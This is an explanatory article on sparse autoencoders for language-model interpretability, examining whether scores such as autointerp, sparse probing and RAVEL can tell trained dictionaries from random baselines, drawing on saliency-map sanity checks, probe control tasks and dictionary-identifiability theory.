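# Do Interpretability Metrics Measure What They Should? Random Baselines and Sparse Autoencoder Features

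## Sparse autoencoders and the scores used to judge them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It splits that activity into thousands of parts, which researchers hope a person can understand one at a time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used standard scores to compare ordinary SAEs with versions that had some weights fixed at random values. The random versions scored about as well as the ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting labelled concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's predictions. These results could mean that the parts an SAE finds are arbitrary, or that the scores miss what matters. They could also mean that the random versions were less random than they look, since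 training still adjusted their other weights. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what an SAE computes and which of its components each score depends on.

### Superposition and the SAE equations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that many SAE experiments use, the residual stream (the main channel between layers) carries 2,304 numbers per token. Most individual numbers or neurons do not stand for one recognisable thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that fires on Korean text, academic citations, web requests and English dialogue. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

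A common explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis a network represents more features than its activation vector has numbers, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activation vectors. "Feature" here means a property that the network itself represents, for instance that the text is in Arabic script. At most 2,304 directions in Gemma's residual stream can be perpendicular to one another, so any further features have to overlap with existing ones, and each adds a little noise to the others. The noise stays manageable as long as only a few features are active at a time. Written out, the hypothesis is that every activation vector x is a sum

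x = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₘgₘ

where the g's are feature directions, m is much larger than the length of x, and nearly all of the coefficients a are zero on any one input.

If that is right, finding the features is a case of an older problem, sparse dictionary learning: given a great many x's, work out the g's and the a's. With more unknown coefficients than numbers in x, the problem would have no unique answer without the assumption that most coefficients are zero. Bricken and colleagues tackled it with an SAE, as did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. An SAE has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

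z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrix W_enc has one row for each unit of the SAE. These units are called latents rather than features because it is an open question whether a given latent matches any feature of the network. The encoder takes the dot product of each row with x and adds a bias, and the function f then sets most of the results to zero. The oldest design uses ReLU for f, which replaces negative values with zero, while the TopK design keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The result is z, a long vector with few non-zero entries. The decoder has one direction per latent, stored as a column of W_dec, and sums these directions weighted by z. The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and the average number of latents active on an input is the SAE's L0.

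Training adjusts the weights to make x̂ close to x while keeping z sparse. The ReLU version minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of z. Training uses no labels. The hope is that rebuilding x from a few directions works best when those are the directions the network uses, so that the columns of W_dec line up with the g's. Cunningham and colleagues point to theory and toy experiments in which a penalty of this kind recovered the features that generated the data, but for language models this remains an assumption. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents, 32 for every number in the activation vector, with L0 between 80 and 320.

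Suppose a toy autoencoder has two-dimensional activation vectors and three latents. Its encoder rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), its decoder directions are the same three vectors, its biases are zero, and f keeps only the largest value. For the input x = (2, 4), the encoder computes 2 for latent 1, 4 for latent 2, and 2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.4 for latent 3. f keeps latent 3's value and sets the others to zero, so z = (0, 0, 4.4). The decoder multiplies latent 3's direction by 4.4 and returns x̂ = (2.64, 3.52). The squared error is 0.64, compared with a squared length of 20 for x.

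If we swap the decoder directions of latents 1 and 3 and leave the encoder alone, latent 3 still fires at 4.4 on this input. Anyone who looked only at which inputs make it fire would notice no change. But its decoder direction is now (1, 0) instead of (0.6, 0.8), so the reconstruction becomes (4.4, 0) and the squared error rises to 21.76, which is worse than returning all zeros.

The encoder determines when a latent fires and how strongly, and the decoder determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues used the same vectors for both. Most later designs train them separately, so researchers can randomise one and train the other, and it matters which one a score depends on.

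### Reconstruction

According to Bricken and colleagues, a decomposition like this is useful if people can describe the inputs on which each latent fires and what changes downstream when its value changes, and if the latents together account for a good part of what the layer does. They also looked for a single number to track progress, as test loss does in ordinary machine learning, but found none satisfactory, and the field has accumulated several numbers instead.

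*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects eight metrics into one suite and applies them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls it the de facto standard. Two of the metrics, feature absorption and unlearning, matter little to the argument over random baselines. Feature absorption measures how often a latent for a general concept ("starts with S") fails to activate because a more specific latent activates in its place. Unlearning measures how well suppressing chosen latents removes hazardous biology knowledge without harming other knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues advise against merging the metrics into one score, since any weighting would be arbitrary. SAE designs also rank differently on different metrics.

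The oldest scores concern reconstruction. Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error of always guessing the average activation vector:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where E is the average over many inputs. A perfect reconstruction gets 1 and the constant guess gets 0. Researchers report the number together with L0, because an SAE that may use more latents per input has an easier job.

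An SAE could, though, capture most of the variance and lose some small component that the model relies on. Loss recovered tests for this by running the model. The evaluator replaces x with x̂ in the middle of the forward pass and measures the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. If H_orig is the loss of the untouched model, H_SAE the loss with the reconstruction in place and H_zero the loss with x set to zero, then

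loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_orig − H_zero)

In an invented example, the original loss is 2.0, zeroing x raises it to 12.0, and using the reconstruction raises it to 2.3, so the score is 0.97. Zeroing a whole layer's activations is very destructive, which makes the denominator large, so a reconstruction that makes the model noticeably worse can still score close to 1.

Both scores depend on the encoder and the decoder together, since both are used to compute x̂. Neither depends on what the latents mean. Karvonen and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly by assigning a latent to each activation vector, but it would explain nothing. They treat a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE.

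### Which inputs make a latent fire

Automated interpretability, or autointerp, measures whether a short description can predict a latent's behaviour. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe one pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The evaluator runs the SAE over about ten million tokens of text, collects 40 short passages on which a latent fires, and shows them, with the active tokens highlighted, to a language model that writes a description. One latent fired on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the model described it roughly as firing on words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. In a second call, a model receives the description without the highlighted passages and predicts where the latent fires on new text. The score measures how accurate these predictions are.

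The variants differ in what the model must predict:

- In simulation, the earliest version, the model predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. Chance is 0.
- In detection, it judges whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. It need not find the token.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks fall on the tokens where the latent really fires.

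A difference between a description's detection and fuzzing scores can help show what is wrong with it. Paulo and colleagues point out that a description can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection if it names the right tokens but leaves out the context in which they activate the feature.

Simulation scores for the first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries included 0.55 for a description about the letter W and words beginning with it, 0.19 for one about legal terms and court cases, and −0.11 for one about actions performed by a subject or object. This early study already used random directions as a comparison. The SAE's latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the final layer.

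SAEBench uses a form of detection on 1,000 latents per SAE. Each latent's test set has fourteen passages: two on which it fires most strongly, two sampled in proportion to its activation, and ten random ones. The score is the judge's accuracy. If the latent fires on none of the random passages, as is mostly the case for a sparse latent, a judge that always answered "does not fire" would be right on ten of fourteen, or 0.71. A score of 0.8 would then be only about 0.09 higher than that judge's score.

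All of these variants depend only on the encoder, because the evaluator records when the latent fires and ignores its decoder direction. Paulo and colleagues proposed an exception, intervention scoring, in which the evaluator activates a latent artificially and tests whether a description predicts the change in the text the model writes. They had found a latent that made the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. The random-baseline studies have mostly used the encoder-only variants.

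Sparse probing goes in the opposite direction, from a known concept to a latent. The evaluator takes labelled texts, such as reviews marked positive or negative, computes the SAE's latents on each text and averages them over the tokens. The evaluator then picks the k latents whose averages differ most between the two classes and trains a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on them (here logistic regression). The score, which again does not involve the decoder, is the probe's accuracy on held-out texts. SAEBench covers 35 such tasks from five datasets, including profession, language and news topic, with k of 1, 2 or 5. With k = 1, a high score means that a single latent tracks the concept fairly well. For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 when they probed single entries of Gemma's residual stream without an SAE. A later variant, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets.

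### Edits to the activation vector

RAVEL, SCR and TPP all change some latents and measure the effects, so they depend on both the SAE's encoder and its decoder. The encoder computes each latent's value, and the decoder determines which direction the activation vector moves when that value changes.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests whether an interpretability method can find one attribute of an entity inside a model and separate it from the others. In SAEBench's version, the evaluator might try to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The SAE encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo". The evaluator copies the values of latents selected by a mask from Tokyo to Paris, then uses the decoder to turn the result back into an activation vector and inserts it into the model. The cause score is the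 rate at which the target attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score is the rate at which the other attributes do not change. Their average is the disentanglement score, which studies of random baselines report as "causal editing".

An edit that did nothing, applied to a perfect reconstruction, would score about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, for an average of 0.5. A supervised method that Karvonen and colleagues trained as an upper reference reached 0.87. The scores of 0.72 and 0.73 in the opening comparison fall between these two values. The evaluator also fits the mask on 7,000 labelled examples, so the score reflects both how well a supervised search can use the dictionary and how the dictionary divides things up by itself.

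Spurious correlation removal (SCR) comes from a procedure called SHIFT, in which a person inspects latents and deletes the irrelevant ones from a biased classifier. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated it by putting a language model in the person's place, and SAEBench replaced that judge with a cheaper numerical ranking. Suppose the training data consist of biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse female. A probe trained to tell the professions apart will pick up gender as well. The evaluator trains a second probe on gender, uses it to rank the latents, sets the top N to zero, and tests the first probe on a balanced set that also has female professors and male nurses. In symbols,

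SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

where the A's are accuracies on the balanced set after the deletion, before it, and for a probe trained directly on profession. If the biased probe gets 0.60, the oracle 0.95 and the repaired probe 0.74, the score is 0.4. "Setting to zero" has a precise meaning here. SAEBench adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after the edit, so the probe receives x minus the sum of zⱼdⱼ over the deleted latents, where dⱼ is latent j's decoder direction. Everything the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place.

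Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) does not need correlated labels. The evaluator takes a dataset with several classes, say five professions, and trains one probe per class. For each class, the evaluator then deletes the N most relevant latents. The TPP score for that class is the accuracy its own probe loses minus the average accuracy the other probes lose. If deleting the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 2, the score for that class is 0.18. Neither SCR nor TPP runs the language model after the edit. They measure how the edit changes what linear probes can recover from the activation vector, whereas RAVEL measures how it changes the model's predictions.

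Chanin tested which metrics respond to the decoder by shuffling the decoder directions of a public Gemma-2-2B SAE among its latents. Each latent kept its firing pattern but got another latent's direction, as in the toy example above.

| Metric | Original SAE | Decoder shuffled | Depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing (k = 5) | 0.858 | 0.857 | encoder |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | encoder |
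| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | both |
| SCR (N = 10) | 0.208 | −0.002 | both |
| TPP (N = 10) | 0.046 | 0.004 | both |

The TPP row is weaker evidence than the others because the original score varied by 0.029 between repeated runs, though the TPP procedure clearly uses the decoder. The RAVEL score falls below 0.5, the score for an edit that does nothing, probably because this is the only test in which SAEBench does not add the reconstruction error back, so a scrambled decoder also ruins the answers that should stay the same. Sparse probing and autointerp test only the encoder, so when an SAE has random decoder directions and a trained encoder, nothing they test is random.

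### Validity, reliability and ground truth

A score is reliable to the degree that it comes out the same when someone repeats the measurement with a new random seed or a fresh sample of text. It is valid to the degree that it measures the quality people take it to measure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studies only the reliability of autointerp and describes reliability as a precondition for any claim of validity. Reliability alone does not make a score valid. For example, the sum of the last digits of an SAE's weights would be perfectly reliable but would give no information about features.

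The straightforward way to validate the scores would be to compare them with ground truth, meaning features known independently of the SAE because somebody built them in or can compute them from the input. Language models have no such list of known features. Researchers can read every weight and activation, but nobody designed the features, and training left no record of which directions represent which features. In the web post introducing *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) state the resulting difficulty: "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is".

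Labelled datasets only partly fill the gap. A label such as "nurse" or "French" describes the text, and the model may not represent that property as a single direction. Chanin gives the example of the letter L, which a model might represent as two features, one for the capital and one for the lower case. An SAE that found both would then score worse under k = 1 probing than one that merged them. Labels also exist for only a small share of the concepts a model represents, so supervised metrics examine only a small fraction of any SAE's latents.

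There may even be no list of features to find. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They also worried that a latent that fires selectively on Arabic script might reflect a pattern in the text that the network doesn't use, because an SAE learns from activations, which carry the structure of the text that produced them. To test this, they deleted the Arabic latent, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and held it at a high value, which changed the text the model generated. Autointerp and sparse probing don't test for such effects because they record only when a latent fires.

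## What a tie with a random baseline can and cannot prove

A random baseline ties with an SAE when the two get about the same score, as in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison. At least four different situations would produce such a tie, and each needs a different follow-up experiment, so a tie alone does not prove that the SAE learned nothing of value.

### Four explanations of a tie

One possible explanation for the tie is that the learned features are arbitrary. Many dictionaries would then reconstruct the activations about equally well, training would arrive at one more or less by chance, and its latents would match the network's own features no better than the baseline's do. In that case, the SAE and the baseline should also tie on a metric that has already distinguished good dictionaries from bad ones where the true features are known. If the SAE matched known features closely and the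 baseline did not, that would count against this explanation.

A tie can also occur because the metric misses a real difference. Sparse probing, for example, cannot detect that a decoder is random. Both the trained dictionary and the baseline may also score near the top or bottom of a metric's scale, or scores may vary so much between runs that they hide a gap of ordinary size. Researchers can check for these problems without knowing which features are real. They can damage a dictionary on purpose to see whether its score drops, score a supervised method and an untrained dictionary on the same scale, and repeat the measurement with new seeds.

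The baseline may also score well because some of its parts were trained. An SAE with random decoder directions can still have a trained encoder. If that encoder is responsible for the score, the score should fall when the researcher randomises the encoder too, or leaves it untrained.

A random baseline can still carry structure from its input. A language model with random weights receives real text, and its activations for "nurse" differ from those for "river" because the tokens differ. An SAE trained on those activations could find latents for particular words even though the network has learned nothing. To test for this, a researcher can feed the random network meaningless token sequences, apply the metric directly to the input vectors, or choose a target property that cannot be determined from single tokens.

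More than one of these explanations can apply to the same tie. For example, when an ordinary SAE ties on autointerp with an SAE in which only the decoder is random, the metric is insensitive and the baseline still has a trained part.

### How far a tie should shift belief

Suppose someone is undecided between two hypotheses: that an SAE's features are arbitrary, or that they are real, in the sense that they match the network's features clearly better than chance. By Bayes' rule,

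P(arbitrary | tie) / P(real | tie) = [P(arbitrary) / P(real)] × [P(tie | arbitrary) / P(tie | real)]

The tie affects the odds only through the last factor, the likelihood ratio. A tie is very likely if the features are arbitrary, but it is strong evidence only if it is also unlikely when the features are real. An insensitive metric, a baseline with trained parts, and structure from the input all increase P(tie | real).

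The numbers in this table are invented. Each row starts from even odds.

| Invented metric | P(tie) if arbitrary | P(tie) if real | Ratio | P(arbitrary) after a tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive, little noise | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Sensitive, very noisy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Ignores the randomised part | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the tie leaves P(arbitrary) unchanged, however many latents the evaluator scores and however small the error bars are. With the noisy metric, a clear win for the SAE shifts P(arbitrary) more than a tie does. A clear win has probability 0.1 if the features are arbitrary and 0.4 if they are real, so it lowers P(arbitrary) from 0.5 to 0.2.

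A few modest doubts can make a tie much weaker evidence that the features are arbitrary. Suppose that, if the features are real, a tie could still result from an insensitive metric with probability 0.3, from trained parts in the baseline with probability 0.2, and from structure in the input with probability 0.1, all independently. Then P(tie | real) is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.50. If P(tie | arbitrary) is 0.9, the tie raises P(arbitrary) from 0.5 to only 0.64. If further experiments cut each of the three probabilities to 0.05, the same tie would raise it to 0.86.

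The likelihood ratios from ties on several metrics can be multiplied only if the metrics fail independently. Three independent ties with a ratio of 1.5 each would give a combined ratio of about 3.4. But autointerp and sparse probing both depend only on the encoder, so when the decoder is randomised, a tie on both is barely stronger evidence than a tie on one.

### Saliency maps and randomised weights

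Image researchers had this argument some years earlier about saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, or how much the score for the chosen class changes when each pixel changes a little. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some popular maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. They proposed two tests. One replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

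For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, an image classifier, block by block from the output down to the input. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed. The maps from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when no trained weights were left. They concluded that Guided Backprop could not help anyone debug a model.

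For other methods, the result depended on the similarity measure. Integrated Gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the input image, and the outline of a bird stayed visible in its maps after many blocks had been randomized. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when computed on absolute pixel values but fell to about zero when the signs were kept.

This test is more direct than the random-baseline tests for SAEs, since it compares the maps themselves. Those tests compare scores, and two dictionaries with no direction in common can get the same score.

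Even so, the conclusion about Guided Backprop did not hold up well. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that a correct map of a network trained on handwritten digits highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may well do the same because the image contains nothing else. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backprop now highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they argue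 that similar maps can come from the choice of task, and that once the task is fair the check may be too weak to choose between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. The usual similarity measure contains a covariance term, so maps of pure noise get an excellent result because they are uncorrelated with each other. The randomisation also leaves much of the network intact. When they randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry activations past each layer unchanged, the network's outputs stayed strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful explanation of a nearly unchanged function should also stay nearly unchanged, but the check would penalise it for that. Guided Backprop, which fails the randomisation check, beat the gradient methods when Binder and colleagues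 blurred the pixels each map ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell. They recommend using the check only to test whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, and never to rank methods that pass.

In their skip-connection result, the baseline kept trained parts. The digit images are close to a case where the structure came from the input. Both similarities were real, but the conclusions drawn from them were wrong.

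### Control tasks for probes

In work on probes, researchers used a second measurement to break a tie. Researchers can train a probe directly on a network's activations, without an SAE, for instance to predict whether a word is a noun or a verb. High accuracy may mean that the activations represent parts of speech, or only that they reveal which word is present and the probe has memorised a tag for each word.

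Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They randomly assigned every word one of 45 tags, kept that tag wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict the tags. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to identify each word and remember its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5.

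They also compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that processed the same word vectors. The linear probe's accuracy was 96.6% on the trained layer and 96.3% on the untrained network, but selectivity was 31.4 and 20.6. Random tags were about ten points harder to learn from the trained layer, so word identity was less accessible there, and the probe must have relied more on something else to do equally well on the real task. The near-tie in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the second layer encodes nothing about parts of speech. The untrained network carried structure from its input, and the control task measured how much of the score that structure could explain.

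Control tasks have their own assumptions. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe got 74.48% on random tags and was the least selective of those compared, which contradicted the paper's other experiments. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that the probe alone learns the random task and the activations deserve no credit for the control score. As Hewitt and Liang themselves say, a probe must recognise a word to recall its tag, and some activations make that easier than others.

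The choice of control also determines what a comparison can show. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which shows how well a probe can do using only position. Another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which tests whether the probe can tell successes from failures there. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control.

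### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper collects similar results from AI, including the finding by Heap and colleagues (2025) that SAEs produce interpretable-looking features on randomly initialised transformers.

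Its proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimate that a method computes from limited data, and to test it against stated alternatives. For a random-network alternative, the researcher applies the same method to B networks with random weights and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. The paper ran the test with 100 random versions of BERT, a widely studied language model, and probes for the sentiment of film reviews. Every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks, although the gap grew in the later layers. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that there is none, so this tie is consistent with either a small real effect or no effect.

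For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings (the input vectors for single tokens) and survives a pass through random layers. A third experiment measured this in Pythia-160m, another small language model, using linear probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. After the names had passed through layers with random weights, probes still explained about 38%. The researchers had left the trained embeddings in place, so the "random" network already contained a good deal of learned geographic information. The trained layers did only a little better, though by the end the difference was far larger than chance would produce.

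Random weights are only one possible baseline. The paper also lists rotated activations, shuffled labels, partly trained checkpoints and networks with a single randomised block, and each tests something different.

Even a good comparison with random networks does not resolve identifiability, which the paper regards as the deeper problem. A question is identifiable if the evidence picks out one answer, apart from differences that nobody cares about. The paper gives a small example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher switches off one node at a time, the output stays correct, so the mechanism could be A, B or both. Preferring the simplest explanation leaves A and B tied. More data of this kind would not help, so the researcher has to run a different experiment, such as forcing A to 1 when X is 0. The output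 becomes 1, which rules out B alone, and the same experiment on B rules out A alone.

### When reconstruction singles out a dictionary

SAEs face the same problem, because training rewards them for reconstruction and several dictionaries may reconstruct equally well. In matrix form, the superposition hypothesis is x = Dz, with the true feature directions as the columns of D and their strengths in z. For any invertible matrix M,

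Dz = (DM)(M⁻¹z)

so the dictionary DM reconstructs x exactly as well as D does. Sparsity is what limits this freedom, since M⁻¹z will usually have many more non-zero entries than z.

Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both are active with varying strengths on every input, the data fill an area of the plane, and any two non-parallel directions can reconstruct the data if the coefficients may be negative. If only one feature is active at a time, the data lie on two lines, and a dictionary of two directions that uses one latent per input must point along those lines to reconstruct the data.

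*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves a general version. The proof assumes that at most k features are active on each input, and that no two different sets of strengths with at most k non-zero entries give the same x (the spark condition). Given enough varied samples, every dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data exactly with k latents per input is the true one, up to the order and scale of its columns. So under these conditions, exact reconstruction does establish that the features are right.

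The theorem's conditions are demanding. One sample size that suffices is k + 1 inputs for every possible combination of k features. With 73,728 features and k = 80, matching the size and lowest L0 of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs, that is more than 10²⁷² inputs. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the result to noisy data. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered dictionary grows in proportion to it. The extension also requires an upper limit on the size of the dictionary, to exclude the trivial solution of one direction per data point. If the learned dictionary is larger than the true one, the guarantee may cover only some of the features.

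The spark condition is easy to violate. The toy dictionary from the previous section had directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using two latents, it can write x = (2, 4) exactly as either 2 of latent 1 plus 4 of latent 2, or 10/3 of latent 3 plus 4/3 of latent 2, so different latents can fire for the same input. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proved that, for some dictionaries, two SAE encoders can reconstruct equally well yet activate different latents on a share of the inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same directions and still differ in which features they detect in a given text.

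They show that the disagreement nearly disappears if reconstruction error is low, the data cover the space densely, features occur in varied combinations, and features that occur together point in sufficiently different directions. For the last condition they require

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

with a small δ, which means that the dictionary roughly preserves the length of a sparse code. Classical theory demands this for every possible combination of latents, which nobody could check. Nelson and colleagues demand it only for combinations that come from pairs of codes in the data. They also suggest testing identifiability by training twice and comparing the results, since an SAE that gives different answers each time cannot be recovering the one true set of features. The converse does not follow, because an SAE could make the same mistake every time.

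*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a mistake of that kind. Take three features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and a network that stores the second and third in opposite directions along one axis. These two partly cancel, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the right directions reconstructs this vector perfectly, but it assigns the features strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weak and the third looks absent. In the paper's model, where the encoder and decoder share weights, SAEs recover the true features in general only when the features are so sparse that hardly any two are active together.

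*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also notes that a larger dictionary supplies more candidate directions, and that an SAE will return a reconstruction whether or not the assumptions behind feature recovery hold. Good explained variance is therefore weak evidence that the features are real, and a tie with a random baseline on explained variance is weak evidence that they are arbitrary.

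A dictionary can also look random and still capture structure in its input. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers compressed small patches of natural photographs to half their size with a random matrix and trained a dictionary on the result. The dictionary's columns looked like noise. But when the researchers correlated each latent's activity with the original patches, they found the striped, edge-like patterns that dictionary learning produces from uncompressed photographs. The random matrix had scrambled the directions but left the input's sparse structure recoverable, and the weights of a random network might do the same.

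### What a failed prediction condemns

Psychologists have long had to validate tests for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed judging such a test by whether its scores fit the predictions of a theory about the quality. If the theory predicts that anxious people do worse under time pressure, people who score high on the anxiety test should do worse too. When such a prediction fails, they wrote, the test may not measure the quality, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been badly designed to check the prediction.

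Expecting an SAE to beat a random baseline assumes that SAEs find real features, that the metric measures how well they do so, and that the baseline lacks those features. A tie shows that at least one of these assumptions is false or that the measurement was too noisy to detect a difference, but we can't tell which from the tie alone. People will tend to blame the metric if they already trust SAEs and the features if they don't.

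Cronbach and Meehl held that anyone who reinterprets a test after a failed prediction needs fresh data to support the new interpretation. Chanin's shuffled decoders provide such data for sparse probing and autointerp, whose scores did not respond to the shuffling. RAVEL's score fell sharply, so Korznikov and colleagues' tie on that metric needs an explanation other than an insensitive metric.

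## Dictionaries trained on random networks

An SAE trained on a network with random weights has no learned features to find. Yet Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that autointerp scores were about the same for trained and random networks at five model sizes.

### Five versions of each network

The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models, and ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each size the researchers compared five versions:

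- The trained network is the ordinary released model.
- In the fully re-randomised network, every weight is a new draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The distribution has the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix it replaces.
- A second re-randomised network keeps the trained embeddings and the matching output weights. Everything else is random.
- The step-0 network has the weights that Pythia had before its first training step, which its developers published.
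- The control keeps the trained weights but replaces the embeddings with fresh Gaussian noise at every position, so "nurse" gets a different vector each time it occurs.

The control is meant to show how latents score when the activations carry no information about which words are in the text. Its latents should score at chance.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 latents for every number in the activation vector and kept 32 of them active per token. Pythia-6.9B's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so each of its SAEs had 262,144 latents. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, both wrote the descriptions and served as the judge.

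They reported the judge's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen correctly marked passage above a randomly chosen wrongly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

### The scores

At every model size, the curves for the trained network and the three random ones were much closer to each other than to the control's. For Pythia-6.9B, Heap and colleagues published individual scores for two randomly chosen latents at each of eight layers. The mean AUROC over those sixteen latents is 0.85 for the trained network, 0.87 for both re-randomised networks, 0.84 for step-0 and 0.49 for the control. The standard error of the trained network's mean is about 0.03, so noise could easily explain the small differences between the trained and random networks, but not the control's much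 lower score.

The pattern was similar with SAEs trained on a billion tokens for two of the models, and with different numbers of latents and of active latents per token. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control.

Reconstruction metrics were also broadly similar for trained and random networks. The re-randomised networks resembled the trained one more closely than step-0 did, especially in the total size of the latents' activations in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because the re-randomised weights have the same overall scale as the trained ones, and training changes that scale a good deal. The re-randomised baselines therefore keep the weight scale that training produced, though step-0 does not and its autointerp scores are nearly as high.

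Loss recovered is uninformative in this comparison because a random network predicts the next token very badly whether or not its layer is zeroed. The score is then a ratio of two differences between high losses, and a high value would not mean that the SAE had preserved anything useful.

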